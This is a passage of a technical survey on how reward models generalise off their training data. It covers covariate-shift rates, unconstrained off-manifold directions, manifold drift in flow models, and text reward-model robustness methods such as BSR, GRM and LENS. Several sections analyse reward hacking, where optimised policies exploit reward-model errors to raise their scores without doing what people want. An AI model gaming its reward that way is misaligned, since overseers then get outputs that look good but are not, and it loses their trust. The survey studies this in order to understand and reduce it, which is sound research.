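For example, the training data might fill D dimensions while the new inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface inside them, so that γ = D − d. A policy that settles into a narrow style within a varied training set would look like this. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, give the best possible rate for a mixture of old and new labels. They credit the original result, for s up to 1, to a 2022 paper by Pathak, Ma and Wainwright. The squared error is $n_{\text{eff}}^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, where

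$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{old}}^{(2s+d)/(2s+D)} + n_{\text{new}}.$$

With D = 10, d = 2 and s = 2, a million old labels are worth about 370 new ones. This is a strong argument for labelling some of the optimised policy's own responses, although the calculation sets constants to 1 and assumes the reward has no structure beyond smoothness. In this example, the new inputs can lie off the surface without affecting the rate, as long as their distance ρ from it is well below 0.37. At larger distances, each new label is worth about $\rho^{-(D-d)}$ old ones, or 256 if ρ is 0.5.

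A shift can also be harmful without any change in dimension. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures how often new inputs fall where the training density p(x) is low. Near x, the training data behave like a sample of size n·p(x), so the squared error there is about $(n\,p(x))^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, up to a ceiling set by the range of the reward. Averaging over new inputs gives, up to logarithms,

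$$\text{squared error} \;\lesssim\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(x)^{-u}\big]\; n^{-u} \qquad\text{for any } u \le \frac{2s}{2s+d}.$$

Zamolodtchikov calls the expectation the transfer function. If this function is finite at the largest allowed u, the shift adds only a constant factor. Otherwise, the rate gets worse.

Suppose that responses differ only in length, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that optimisation increases the average length. With s = 1 and d = 1, the theorem gives:

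| Average length after optimisation | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient C | Squared error | Factor to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 1 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 |
| 25% longer | 0.03 | 1.03 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 |
| twice as long | 0.31 | infinite | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| four times as long | 1.6 | infinite | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 |

When the average length doubles, the coverage bound becomes useless even though the KL divergence is only 0.31. A small KL budget therefore doesn't guarantee a small coverage coefficient. The reward can still be learned in this example because it is smooth and limited in size, and because the training data includes some very long responses, though few.

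### Directions that receive no gradient

None of these results helps with an input away from the surface the training data lie on. The density ratio does not exist there. The restricted divergence is infinite if the class contains a function that is zero on the surface but not off it, such as the distance from the surface. Methods that average nearby labels have no nearby labels to use, and Wang, Deb and Mukherjee note that training data are of little or no value to these methods when the old and new inputs don't overlap. If two rewards agree everywhere on the surface, they assign the same probability to any given comparison there, so we can't distinguish them however many such comparisons we collect.

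What the reward model does off the surface then depends on how it was built and trained. Consider the simplest reward model, with score w·x, and suppose that the training inputs vary in only d directions, while w also has weights for 10,000 others. If z is the chosen input minus the rejected one, a gradient step on one comparison is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot z)\big)\,z,$$

where η is the learning rate. Since z has no component in the other 10,000 directions, the weights there never change. If each starts at about 0.01 in size, together they form a slope of length

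$$0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.$$

Suppose the reward model has also perfectly learned a slope of length 1 along the surface. The score then rises fastest in the direction halfway between that slope and the leftover weights. Moving a distance of 1 in that direction raises the score by 1.41, but only 0.71 of that comes from the part that the model learned. Moving the same distance along the learned slope would raise the true reward by 1.

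Held-out comparisons cannot reveal this problem, because the leftover weights cancel out of every comparison between inputs on the surface. Adding random noise to the inputs probably won't reveal it either. A random step of length 1 off the surface is almost perpendicular to the leftover slope, so it typically changes the score by only 0.01. An optimiser that follows the gradient gets the full effect of that slope.

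Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, reduces the leftover slope. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, t steps multiply the slope by about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 50,000 steps reduce it to about 0.7% of its initial value. In a short fine-tuning run with the same λ but η = 0.00001, 1,000 steps reduce it by only 0.1%.

Even complete decay doesn't recover the true reward. The reward model's score would no longer change when an input moves off the surface, but people usually care about such changes. A photograph of the mug covered in static would score the same as the clean photograph, so optimising the score would neither add static nor remove it. In a reward model built from a language model, most weights come from pretraining instead of random numbers, so the slopes off the surface might be better or worse than chance.

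The number of unconstrained directions is D − d only if the surface is flat. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but spans a plane, so comparisons of points on it determine a linear reward everywhere in the plane. They don't determine the reward if a more flexible model can add any multiple of $\|x\|^2-1$ to the score. This term is zero on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, so adding it doesn't affect the comparisons, but it changes the score everywhere else in the plane.

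### Neural networks off the surface

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) treats the corresponding problem for a small neural network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to change the network's output a lot. The network has m hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

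Training changes only the $w_i$. Each of their coordinates starts with variance 1/D, a standard choice, and each $u_i$ is $\pm1/\sqrt m$.

The argument for the linear model carries over. The gradient for $w_i$ is always a combination of training inputs, so the part of $w_i$ outside their subspace keeps its random starting value. At a training input, the slope outside the subspace is the sum of $u_i$ times these leftover parts over the units that are switched on. Its length is about

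$$\sqrt{\text{share of units switched on}\times\frac{D-d}{D}},$$

or 0.7 if half the units are on and d is much smaller than D. For D = 10,000, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the linear example. An image whose pixel values are around 1 has a length of about 100, so altering it by 1% in the worst direction changes the output by about 0.7. Neither a wider network nor longer training reduces this slope.

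Inputs can also lie beyond the range of the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that a ReLU network's output becomes almost linear along a straight line from the origin soon after the line leaves that range. The paper proves this for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such networks extrapolate well if the true function is linear, but generally not if it curves.

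Suppose the true reward is how much people like an answer, and for an answer of x hundred words it equals $8x - x^2$. This peaks at 400 words, but no training answer is longer than 300. At 300 words the true reward is 15 and rising by 2 per hundred words. A network that continues this trend in a straight line gives an 800-word answer a score of 25, although its true reward is 0. If the score keeps rising along even one line from the origin, it has no maximum, so only the KL penalty or a limit on possible inputs can stop the optimiser.

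### Asking a generator for more than it has seen

In the linear example, we assumed that an optimiser could move inputs in any direction, but a generator trained on real data has some tendency to produce outputs near that data. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses how much this helps. Diffusion models generate images or other designs by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Yuan and colleagues fit a reward model to a small labelled dataset and use it to score a much larger unlabelled one. They then train a diffusion model to produce designs with any requested score *a*.

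The designs lie in a d-dimensional linear subspace of a D-dimensional space. The true reward is a linear function g within the subspace, plus a term h that depends on the distance from it. If $P_a$ is the ideal distribution of designs with predicted reward a, and P is what the diffusion model actually produces, the shortfall from the requested reward satisfies

$$a - \mathbb{E}_P[\text{true reward}] \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_a}|\hat r-g|}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big|}_{\text{on-support error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[-h]}_{\text{off-support error}}.$$

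In the original paper, h increases as designs leave the subspace, so it would count as a bonus. The journal version, *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), defines h as a penalty but gives it a plus sign in the bound, which would mean that the penalty reduces the shortfall. The form above uses the signs that follow from their definitions.

The three errors respond differently to dimension and to the requested reward. With n labelled designs, the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{(a^2+d)\,d/n}$, leaving out logarithms and constants. It doesn't involve D, and Li, Yuan and colleagues prove a similar bound for comparisons. The on-support error grows in proportion to a while a is below d, and as a² once a is above d, because such designs are then too rare in the training data. (They derive this change for the case in which the spread of the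 data within the subspace is known.)

The off-support error depends on how well the diffusion model has learned the subspace, and therefore on the $n_1$ unlabelled designs. Generation stops just before all the noise is gone, and the remaining noise alone leaves designs at a distance of about $\sqrt{t_0D}$ from the subspace, where

$$t_0 = \left(\frac{Dd^2+D^2d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6}.$$

In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, D is 64 and d is 16. With a million unlabelled designs and constants set to 1, the distance is about 6.5, while a typical design has length 4. Halving this distance takes 4,096 times as many designs. The guarantee is therefore weak where the reward model is unreliable, and the distance also grows with the requested reward. Removing more noise would bring designs closer to the subspace, but would worsen the bound on the on-support error. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil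 Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, note that the analysis does not cover classifier-free guidance, the method that most current diffusion models use to follow instructions.

In the journal version of the simulation, the penalty is five times the squared distance from the subspace. As predicted, the true reward rose almost in step with small requested values, then fell as the requests became more extreme. The distance from the subspace and the shift within it grew together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

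Li, Yuan and colleagues found a similar decline for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used a diffusion model to generate sequences of movements for a requested total reward. The maximum possible total was 400, but the actual total started to fall once they requested more than 320. They ran ten episodes per request, which is enough to see a trend but not to locate the peak precisely. They did not measure whether the failed movements were unlike anything in the training data or just rare in it.

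Both teams also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A fixed network stood in for the human judge, and a reward model learned to predict that network's scores on small photographs. As the requested score rose, the reward model rated the generated images more highly, but the gap between its predictions and the fixed network's scores widened. The images became more colourful and then visibly worse. The fixed network was not trained to judge image quality, so this experiment measures errors in predicting the network's scores rather than people's.

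### Manifold drift

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, study flow models, which turn noise into images by moving it along learned paths. They argue that leaving the surface, which they call manifold drift, is a root cause of reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what people wanted. Drift occurs when preference training makes a model produce outputs that the pretrained model could not have produced.

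In theory, KL-regularised training should never cause this, because its exact solution only reweights outputs that the starting policy could already produce. But exact probabilities take too much computation for flow models. FlowDPO is a version of direct preference optimisation for these models, and its loss instead compares how accurately the model predicts the paths to preferred and rejected images. Training can lower this loss by making the predictions for rejected images worse, and the loss doesn't require the altered paths to end at realistic images.

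Han and colleagues prove that if a gradient step moves an output even slightly at right angles to a smooth surface, every sufficiently small step of that kind takes it off the surface. The theorem does not show how often this happens or how far outputs move. To measure that, they trained models on a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred regions, and counted outputs as on the surface if they were within 0.15 of it vertically:

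| Training method | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| Training on preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, plus training on preferred examples | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, their proposed method | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO satisfied the preference almost perfectly but left the surface completely. Training only on the preferred examples satisfied the preference equally well and stayed mostly on the surface, so satisfying the preference did not require leaving it. ThermoDPO-weighted adds a term that keeps the model accurate on preferred examples, which seems to be the important part.

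The evidence from real images is weaker. Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for how accurately the image rendered text. At a guidance setting of 4.5, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, but lowered the prompt-following score from 0.63 to 0.46 and the human-preference score from 8.68 to 6.83. At a setting of 2.0, it raised text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and the human-preference score from 5.38 to 7.18, while the prompt-following score fell from 0.53 to 0.49. The paper compares all results with the untrained model at 4.5, which makes those at 2.0 look like a loss of quality. Han and colleagues couldn't measure drift directly, because nobody knows the surface on which real images lie.

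FlowDPO also trains on pairs without a separate reward model, so the toy experiment shows that an optimiser can leave the surface, but doesn't show that a reward model caused this by overrating points off the surface. The reward model's leftover slope pulls the optimiser off the surface in the linear example, whereas in manifold drift the training method can push outputs off it even without such a slope. The two problems could reinforce each other.

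### How much of this applies to text?

A flow model can change any pixel by a tiny amount, whereas a language model can only choose different tokens. An optimiser therefore cannot move a language model's hidden state freely in 10,000 directions. It can only reach hidden states that some text produces, and we don't yet know how many of the unconstrained directions this leaves within reach. Most transformers also rescale the final hidden state to a roughly fixed length before the reward head, so the score cannot rise without limit along a straight line. The results for robots may transfer more readily to other systems with continuous movements than to text.

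A language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so strictly speaking no text lies outside the starting policy's range. But some kinds of text are so rare that the reward model may have no training examples of them, just as if the policy could never produce them. Suppose the starting policy produces some kind of response once in ten billion times. Among the 200,000 responses in 100,000 comparisons, the chance of finding even one of this kind is 1 in 50,000. Yet a KL budget of 10 allows the optimised policy to give such responses up to 46% of the time. A budget of this size limits how far the policy can concentrate on rare text, but does not keep it near the training data.

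It is also less certain that text lies near a smooth surface. The experiments with images and robots therefore make it plausible that reward models fail on unusual text, but don't show how often or on which texts.

### The two effects of low dimension

Reducing d from 10 to 2 can cut the number of labelled inputs needed by a factor of 10,000. If D is 10,000 and the surface is flat, it also slightly raises the number of unconstrained directions, from 9,990 to 9,998. A reward model can therefore become very accurate on held-out comparisons with few labels, while its behaviour in almost every direction still depends on its starting weights. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the already small error on the surface but not the large error away from it.

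Comparisons that include inputs off the data manifold would help, but covering every direction takes many of them. For a reward that is linear in known features, the bound from the section on reward-learning rates requires about 400 comparisons per feature for a squared error of 0.01, or 4 million for 10,000 features. If people simply dislike inputs more the further they are from the manifold, distance is one extra feature and adds only about 400 comparisons. Using this feature requires a way to measure distance, which a generator trained on plenty of unlabelled data might provide. It also assumes that leaving the manifold is always bad. Han and colleagues accept that leaving it can be an improvement when the pretrained model is weak, and a penalty on distance would then discourage outputs that people prefer.

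## How accurate are reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Reward models for text lose almost no accuracy on new prompts drawn from the same collection as their training data, but they lose several percentage points when the responses come from unfamiliar language models. The best-supported remedy tested so far is to preserve the reward model's ability to generate text. Most of these tests involve no optimisation against the reward model, so they probably understate the errors that a policy trained against it would exploit.

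### Recent tests

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a prompt calls for. Each item contains four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt suited to its style. In an item on the definition of armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a terse, formal response, while a request from a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a casual, wordy one. Each prompt comes in three wordings, giving 12 prompts per item. A reward model that always favours the same style is right for only a quarter of these prompts, which is no better than guessing.

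Four reward models with about 8 billion weights had average accuracies between 64.7% and 70.0%, and all four did worst on reasoning. The newer of two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 scored 3.3 points higher than the older one. These scores don't show how much accuracy the models lost because the items were unfamiliar, since there is no matching set of familiar items for comparison.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for cases on which two reward models disagree most. An outside judge then decides which model was right, and a Bradley–Terry fit to these decisions ranks the models. This saves a lot of labelling, because if two models disagree on 5% of pairs, only about 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen labels help to tell them apart. The method exposed systematic failures,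 but its win rates come from selected disagreements, so they don't measure accuracy on typical text.

A change in test format can also lower scores in a way that looks like a loss of accuracy. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark with new human-written prompts, than on the original RewardBench. Most RewardBench 2 items require the model to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, so the format could account for much of the drop even if the new prompts were no harder.

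### New prompts and new responses

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair in place of human annotators. The four test sets covered each combination of prompts seen or unseen in training with responses from the original 17 models or from four others.

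For three of the test sets, they report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. If there are no ties, the share ranked correctly is (1 + τ)/2. The table uses this formula to give all results for ordinary Bradley–Terry training as percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Base model | Familiar prompts and models | New prompts | New responding models | Both new |
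|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

New prompts alone changed accuracy by less than one point. When the responses also came from unfamiliar models, accuracy fell by a further 3.5 to 6.3 points.

Prompts may still matter, because the new ones were a random part of the same dataset and so covered the same kinds of topic as the training prompts. The new responses may also have been harder to rank. The original 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B, whereas the four new ones were all small instruction-following models, whose responses were probably closer in quality. If a reward model's errors are Gaussian and independent of the true reward differences, its accuracy falls from 85% to about 79% when those differences shrink by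 a third and its errors stay the same size. Measuring how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity would require comparing pairs with similar gold reward differences.

LeVine and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about responses in 2023. They reported that a reward model became less accurate when either prompts or responses differed from its training data, and that it was more sensitive to changes in responses. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to its accuracy. The greater sensitivity to responses is a problem for RLHF because optimisation changes the responses even when developers choose familiar prompts.

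### Explicit and implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, but the policy it trains still implies a reward. Solving the earlier formula for the best KL-regularised policy for the reward gives

$$\text{implicit reward} = \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

A response therefore has a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely. The constant cancels when we compare two responses, so we can test this reward on the same pairs as an ordinary (explicit) reward model.

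Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in 2024. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward was on average 3 percentage points less accurate across five shifted test settings, and 7 points less accurate in the worst. This may be because the implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so two responses with the same meaning but different wording can get quite different rewards. An explicit head can give them similar scores if their hidden states are similar. The gap is about as large as the accuracy loss on responses from unfamiliar models in the table above, so the choice between the two methods matters in practice.

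### Controlling the size of the scores

Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to the spread in the lengths (norms) of hidden states. A linear head's score is the product of three numbers:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

where w is the head's list of weights, h is the hidden state and ψ is the angle between them. Once a pair is ranked correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss can still fall if the score difference grows. The length of w started near 1 and stayed there in their experiments, so the differences grew mainly through the hidden states. During training, the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart, and the distances between them became more uneven. The range of norms also differed between familiar and unfamiliar data.

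They tested alternative losses to see whether limiting this growth helps. A loss that pushes scores further apart gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on all four test sets. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding larger differences beyond a fixed margin, did slightly better than ordinary training on some sets and worse on others. Dividing each score difference by $\sqrt{r_{\text{chosen}}^2 + r_{\text{rejected}}^2}$, which removes the effect of size, did worst of all, so the size of a score evidently carries useful information. After this division the difference can never exceed $\sqrt2$, so the model can never assign a choice a probability above about 80%, however clear the choice is.

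Their own remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of m comparisons:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(r_{i,\text{chosen}}+r_{i,\text{rejected}}\big)\right)^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is proportional to the batch's average score, so it pushes every score in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. Scores of +50 and −50 cancel and incur no penalty. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the penalty restrains extreme scores because the gradient for each response is proportional to its own score.

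If we write the two scores in a pair as $a+b$ and $a-b$, then b drops out of the penalty, so the penalty places no direct limit on the difference between them. Averaged over random batches, it equals

$$\lambda\left(\mu^2 + \frac{V}{m}\right),$$

where μ is the mean of a over all prompts and V is its variance. With 128 pairs per batch, the main effect is to hold the overall average near zero, which the comparisons alone leave undetermined. Hong and colleagues did observe a narrower and more consistent range of norms with BSR, but their derivation doesn't explain why.

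When both the prompts and the responding models were new, BSR raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by 0.03 to 1.2 percentage points, with the larger gains in the 3B models. These gains are at most about a third of the loss caused by unfamiliar responding models. BSR constrains the representation and adds no new kinds of text or outside knowledge.

It seems to make an 8B model rely less on style. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one. In its hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the correct one does. The table gives accuracy in percent.

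| Strength of the penalty, λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The gains on hard pairs almost exactly match the losses on normal and easy ones. A model that gave less weight to style would show this pattern even if it were no better at recognising errors. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because other developers had trained the ordinary model.

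A reward model that relies less on style can still be worthwhile when a policy is optimised against it. A policy trained with the λ = 0.001 model gave responses 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary model. Its length-corrected win rate was about the same (9.0% versus 8.4%), so the policy mainly became more concise.

### Keeping the ability to generate text

Reward-model training can damage useful features that the language model learned earlier. The new head starts with random weights, so the first gradient steps push the hidden states in directions that have little to do with preference. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original language-model head alongside the reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

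$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{preference loss} + \alpha\times\text{text-generation loss}.$$

In the simplest version of their method, GRM, the second term trains the model to assign a high probability to the preferred response. The hidden states must therefore stay useful for predicting text, which limits how far they can adapt to quirks of the comparisons. This protects the model's existing knowledge, but GRM uses no additional data.

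Yang and colleagues motivate this loss by training the reward model against an adversarial policy optimised for high scores. In the exact solution, the reward determines the policy, as in the formula above. GRM drops this connection by giving the two heads separate weights, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the method works.

The experiments used 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. Two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, provided unfamiliar prompts and responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models based on Gemma 2B.

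| Training method | Comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new head only | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Frozen language model, new head only | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
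| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The ordinary model scored higher on HHH-Alignment than on held-out data from its own training source, which shows that comparing scores across datasets doesn't directly measure how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar data, since datasets also differ in difficulty and label quality. Comparing methods on the same dataset is more informative. On both unfamiliar datasets, GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons scored higher than the ordinary model trained on 400,000.

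The extra data barely improved the frozen model, perhaps because its representation holds some of the relevant features in a form that the head can't use. GRM lets the representation change, but limits the change to preserve what pretraining provided.

With 400,000 training comparisons, GRM raised the RewardBench score of a 7B model based on Mistral from 76.3% to 79.5%. With 40,000, it raised the score from 68.2% to 78.3%. Most of the second gain came from the reasoning questions, where scores fluctuate a lot. A GRM version of Gemma 2B scored 77.0% on them after 40,000 comparisons but only 69.3% after 400,000. An 8B GRM model provides more reliable evidence. It was compared with a reward model that had the same base model and training data, and it scored 87.0% overall against 84.7%.

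Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gains in accuracy hold up when responses are optimised against the reward model. They trained proxy reward models on datasets of 20,000 comparisons and used a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the gold standard. With best-of-N sampling for N up to 405, the 7B version of GRM selected responses with an average gold reward of about 1.5, while the ordinary 7B reward model reached about 0.5. (A single random response scores zero.) For some of the other methods, the gold reward levelled off or declined once the KL divergence exceeded 4, which corresponds to N of about 150.

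The difference was clearer with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold reward began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models, even as their own scores kept rising, whereas both rose together with GRM. GRM still reached gold rewards above 1.0, without a large decline afterwards, when a random 25% of training labels were reversed. Real labelling mistakes are less random. If judges consistently favour confident but wrong answers, a text-generation loss on the answers they preferred does not correct that bias.

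### Generating new comparisons in latent space

One can also give the model more examples instead of constraining it. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) creates synthetic comparisons without writing new text. The method, LENS, takes the final hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, each a list of 4,096 numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses each list to 16 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. LENS adds a little noise to the 16 numbers, reconstructs a full hidden state, and keeps the original label. A small network then learns to score both real and synthetic hidden states.

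This directly uses the idea that data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Every reconstructed hidden state lies on a surface of at most 16 dimensions, so the noise moves examples along that surface. The limit of 16 was a design choice, though it falls within the range of dimension estimates reported earlier for language models.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human comparisons. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a separate gold reward model. The columns show how many times larger the dataset became.

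| Method, on the HH-RLHF dataset | Original data | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Noise added directly to the 4,096 numbers | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

Adding noise along the learned surface helped, but adding it in all 4,096 directions did not. However, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, and the responses came from a language model that hadn't been optimised. Noise in every direction might reduce the arbitrary slopes away from the surface, but this test would hardly show it. LENS widens coverage near examples that people have already judged, but it cannot provide judgements about new topics or styles.

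With only 1,000 comparisons, a small network trained on frozen hidden states scored almost as well as training the whole model (1.43 against 1.49). In Yang and colleagues' experiments with at least 40,000 comparisons, freezing the model clearly hurt performance. The models and tests differ, but the pattern makes sense because freezing the model leaves less to learn, which helps when data is scarce but limits how much the model can improve with more.

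Keeping the original labels is safe only if the noise doesn't change which response is better. LENS's first theorem limits how much the reward difference can shrink, depending on the noise and the reconstruction error, so only close preferences can be reversed. Tao and colleagues checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons. The average reward difference was 2.86 for real pairs and 2.64 for synthetic ones, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their order.

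The second theorem is meant to show when synthetic data reduce the error. Suppose LENS expands n comparisons to $an$. More examples reduce the random error, but imperfect reconstructions introduce a bias, assumed to fall as $n^{-p}$. Dividing the error bound with synthetic data by the one without gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt a} + \left(1-\frac1a\right)\rho\,n^{1/2-p}.$$

The constant ρ compares the size of the bias with that of the random error. A value below 1 means that the bound improves. As a grows, the expression approaches $\rho\,n^{1/2-p}$. If p is below 1/2, this is less than 1 only when n is small enough:

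$$n < \left(\frac1\rho\right)^{1/(1/2-p)}.$$

The paper reverses this inequality in its last step and concludes that n has to be large. With the paper's own estimates, p = 0.26 and ρ = 0.37, the bound improves only for fewer than about 66 comparisons. At n = 1,000, unlimited synthetic data would make the bound 1.9 times as large, and no choice of a would improve it. The bound would improve for large datasets only if the reconstruction error fell faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

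In the experiments, LENS's fourfold expansion helped at every dataset size from 100 to 50,000 comparisons. This is consistent with the corrected condition, because a worse upper bound above 66 comparisons doesn't imply a larger error, but the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. Its random-error term also depends on the 4,096 coordinates of the hidden state, so it doesn't account for the 16-dimensional surface that seems to make the method work.

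### Learning preferences on a larger scale first

A third approach is to train the reward model on broader data before training it on the comparisons for a particular task. WorldPM, published in 2025, trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 15 million comparisons from public internet forums. The models improved steadily with scale at detecting deceptive responses, and the larger ones also improved on questions with objective answers. Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend, which fits the earlier finding that one score cannot represent people who disagree. Training on forum votes widens coverage and adds prior knowledge, but the votes also reflect the tastes of forum users.

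POLAR, also from 2025, needs no human labels for its pretraining. It learns to recognise whether two responses come from the same policy, then uses a smaller set of human preferences to learn which differences matter. This could help with the shift that hurt accuracy most in Hong and colleagues' tests, because its pretraining covers responses from many policies. Its developers report that a 7B version reached 81.0% accuracy on science and mathematics tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading reward models. However, POLAR scores each response against a reference answer, which ordinary reward models don't receive, so the improvement doesn't come from pretraining alone.

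Neither method guarantees accuracy on responses that a policy produces only after heavy optimisation, since even millions of forum posts may include nothing like them.

### Dimension and accuracy under shift

To connect these results with the theory, one would want to measure the intrinsic dimension of a reward model's hidden states together with its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues come close by measuring effective rank, which counts the directions over which hidden states are spread. If $p_j$ is the j-th singular value of the matrix of hidden states divided by the sum of all of them, then

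$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10, while two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The table shows the results for 8B models on their training data and on RM-Bench.

| Training method | Training data | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.3 | 33.8 |
| BSR | 33.5 | 33.6 |

Ordinary training compressed the training data into fewer directions, and unfamiliar data spread over about ten more. This resembles the linear example in the previous section, where the comparisons constrained the score only in directions in which the training data varied. The BSR model showed almost no difference between the same two datasets, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to RM-Bench being more varied than the training data.

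A representation that is more compact on the training data therefore need not generalise better. The reward model with the lower rank on its training data was no more accurate overall (both scored about 70%) and did worse on hard pairs. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, image networks with lower-dimensional representations were more accurate. Two reward models are too few to establish a general relationship.

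Effective rank also differs from intrinsic dimension. The mug photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but their effective rank can be much higher because the surface they lie on can curve through many directions. The two measures may still be correlated in practice, since Schulte and Rügamer found that common estimates of intrinsic dimension closely follow how evenly variance is spread over directions. But the sample-size theorems depend on the number of occupied cells, and knowing that effective rank changed from 23 to 34 isn't enough to work out how that number changed.

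## How does reward-model error become overoptimisation?

Optimisation selects responses for their scores, so it favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as those that are actually good. Often this only makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the reward model's score. The gold reward falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those with somewhat lower scores.

### The best of N noisy scores

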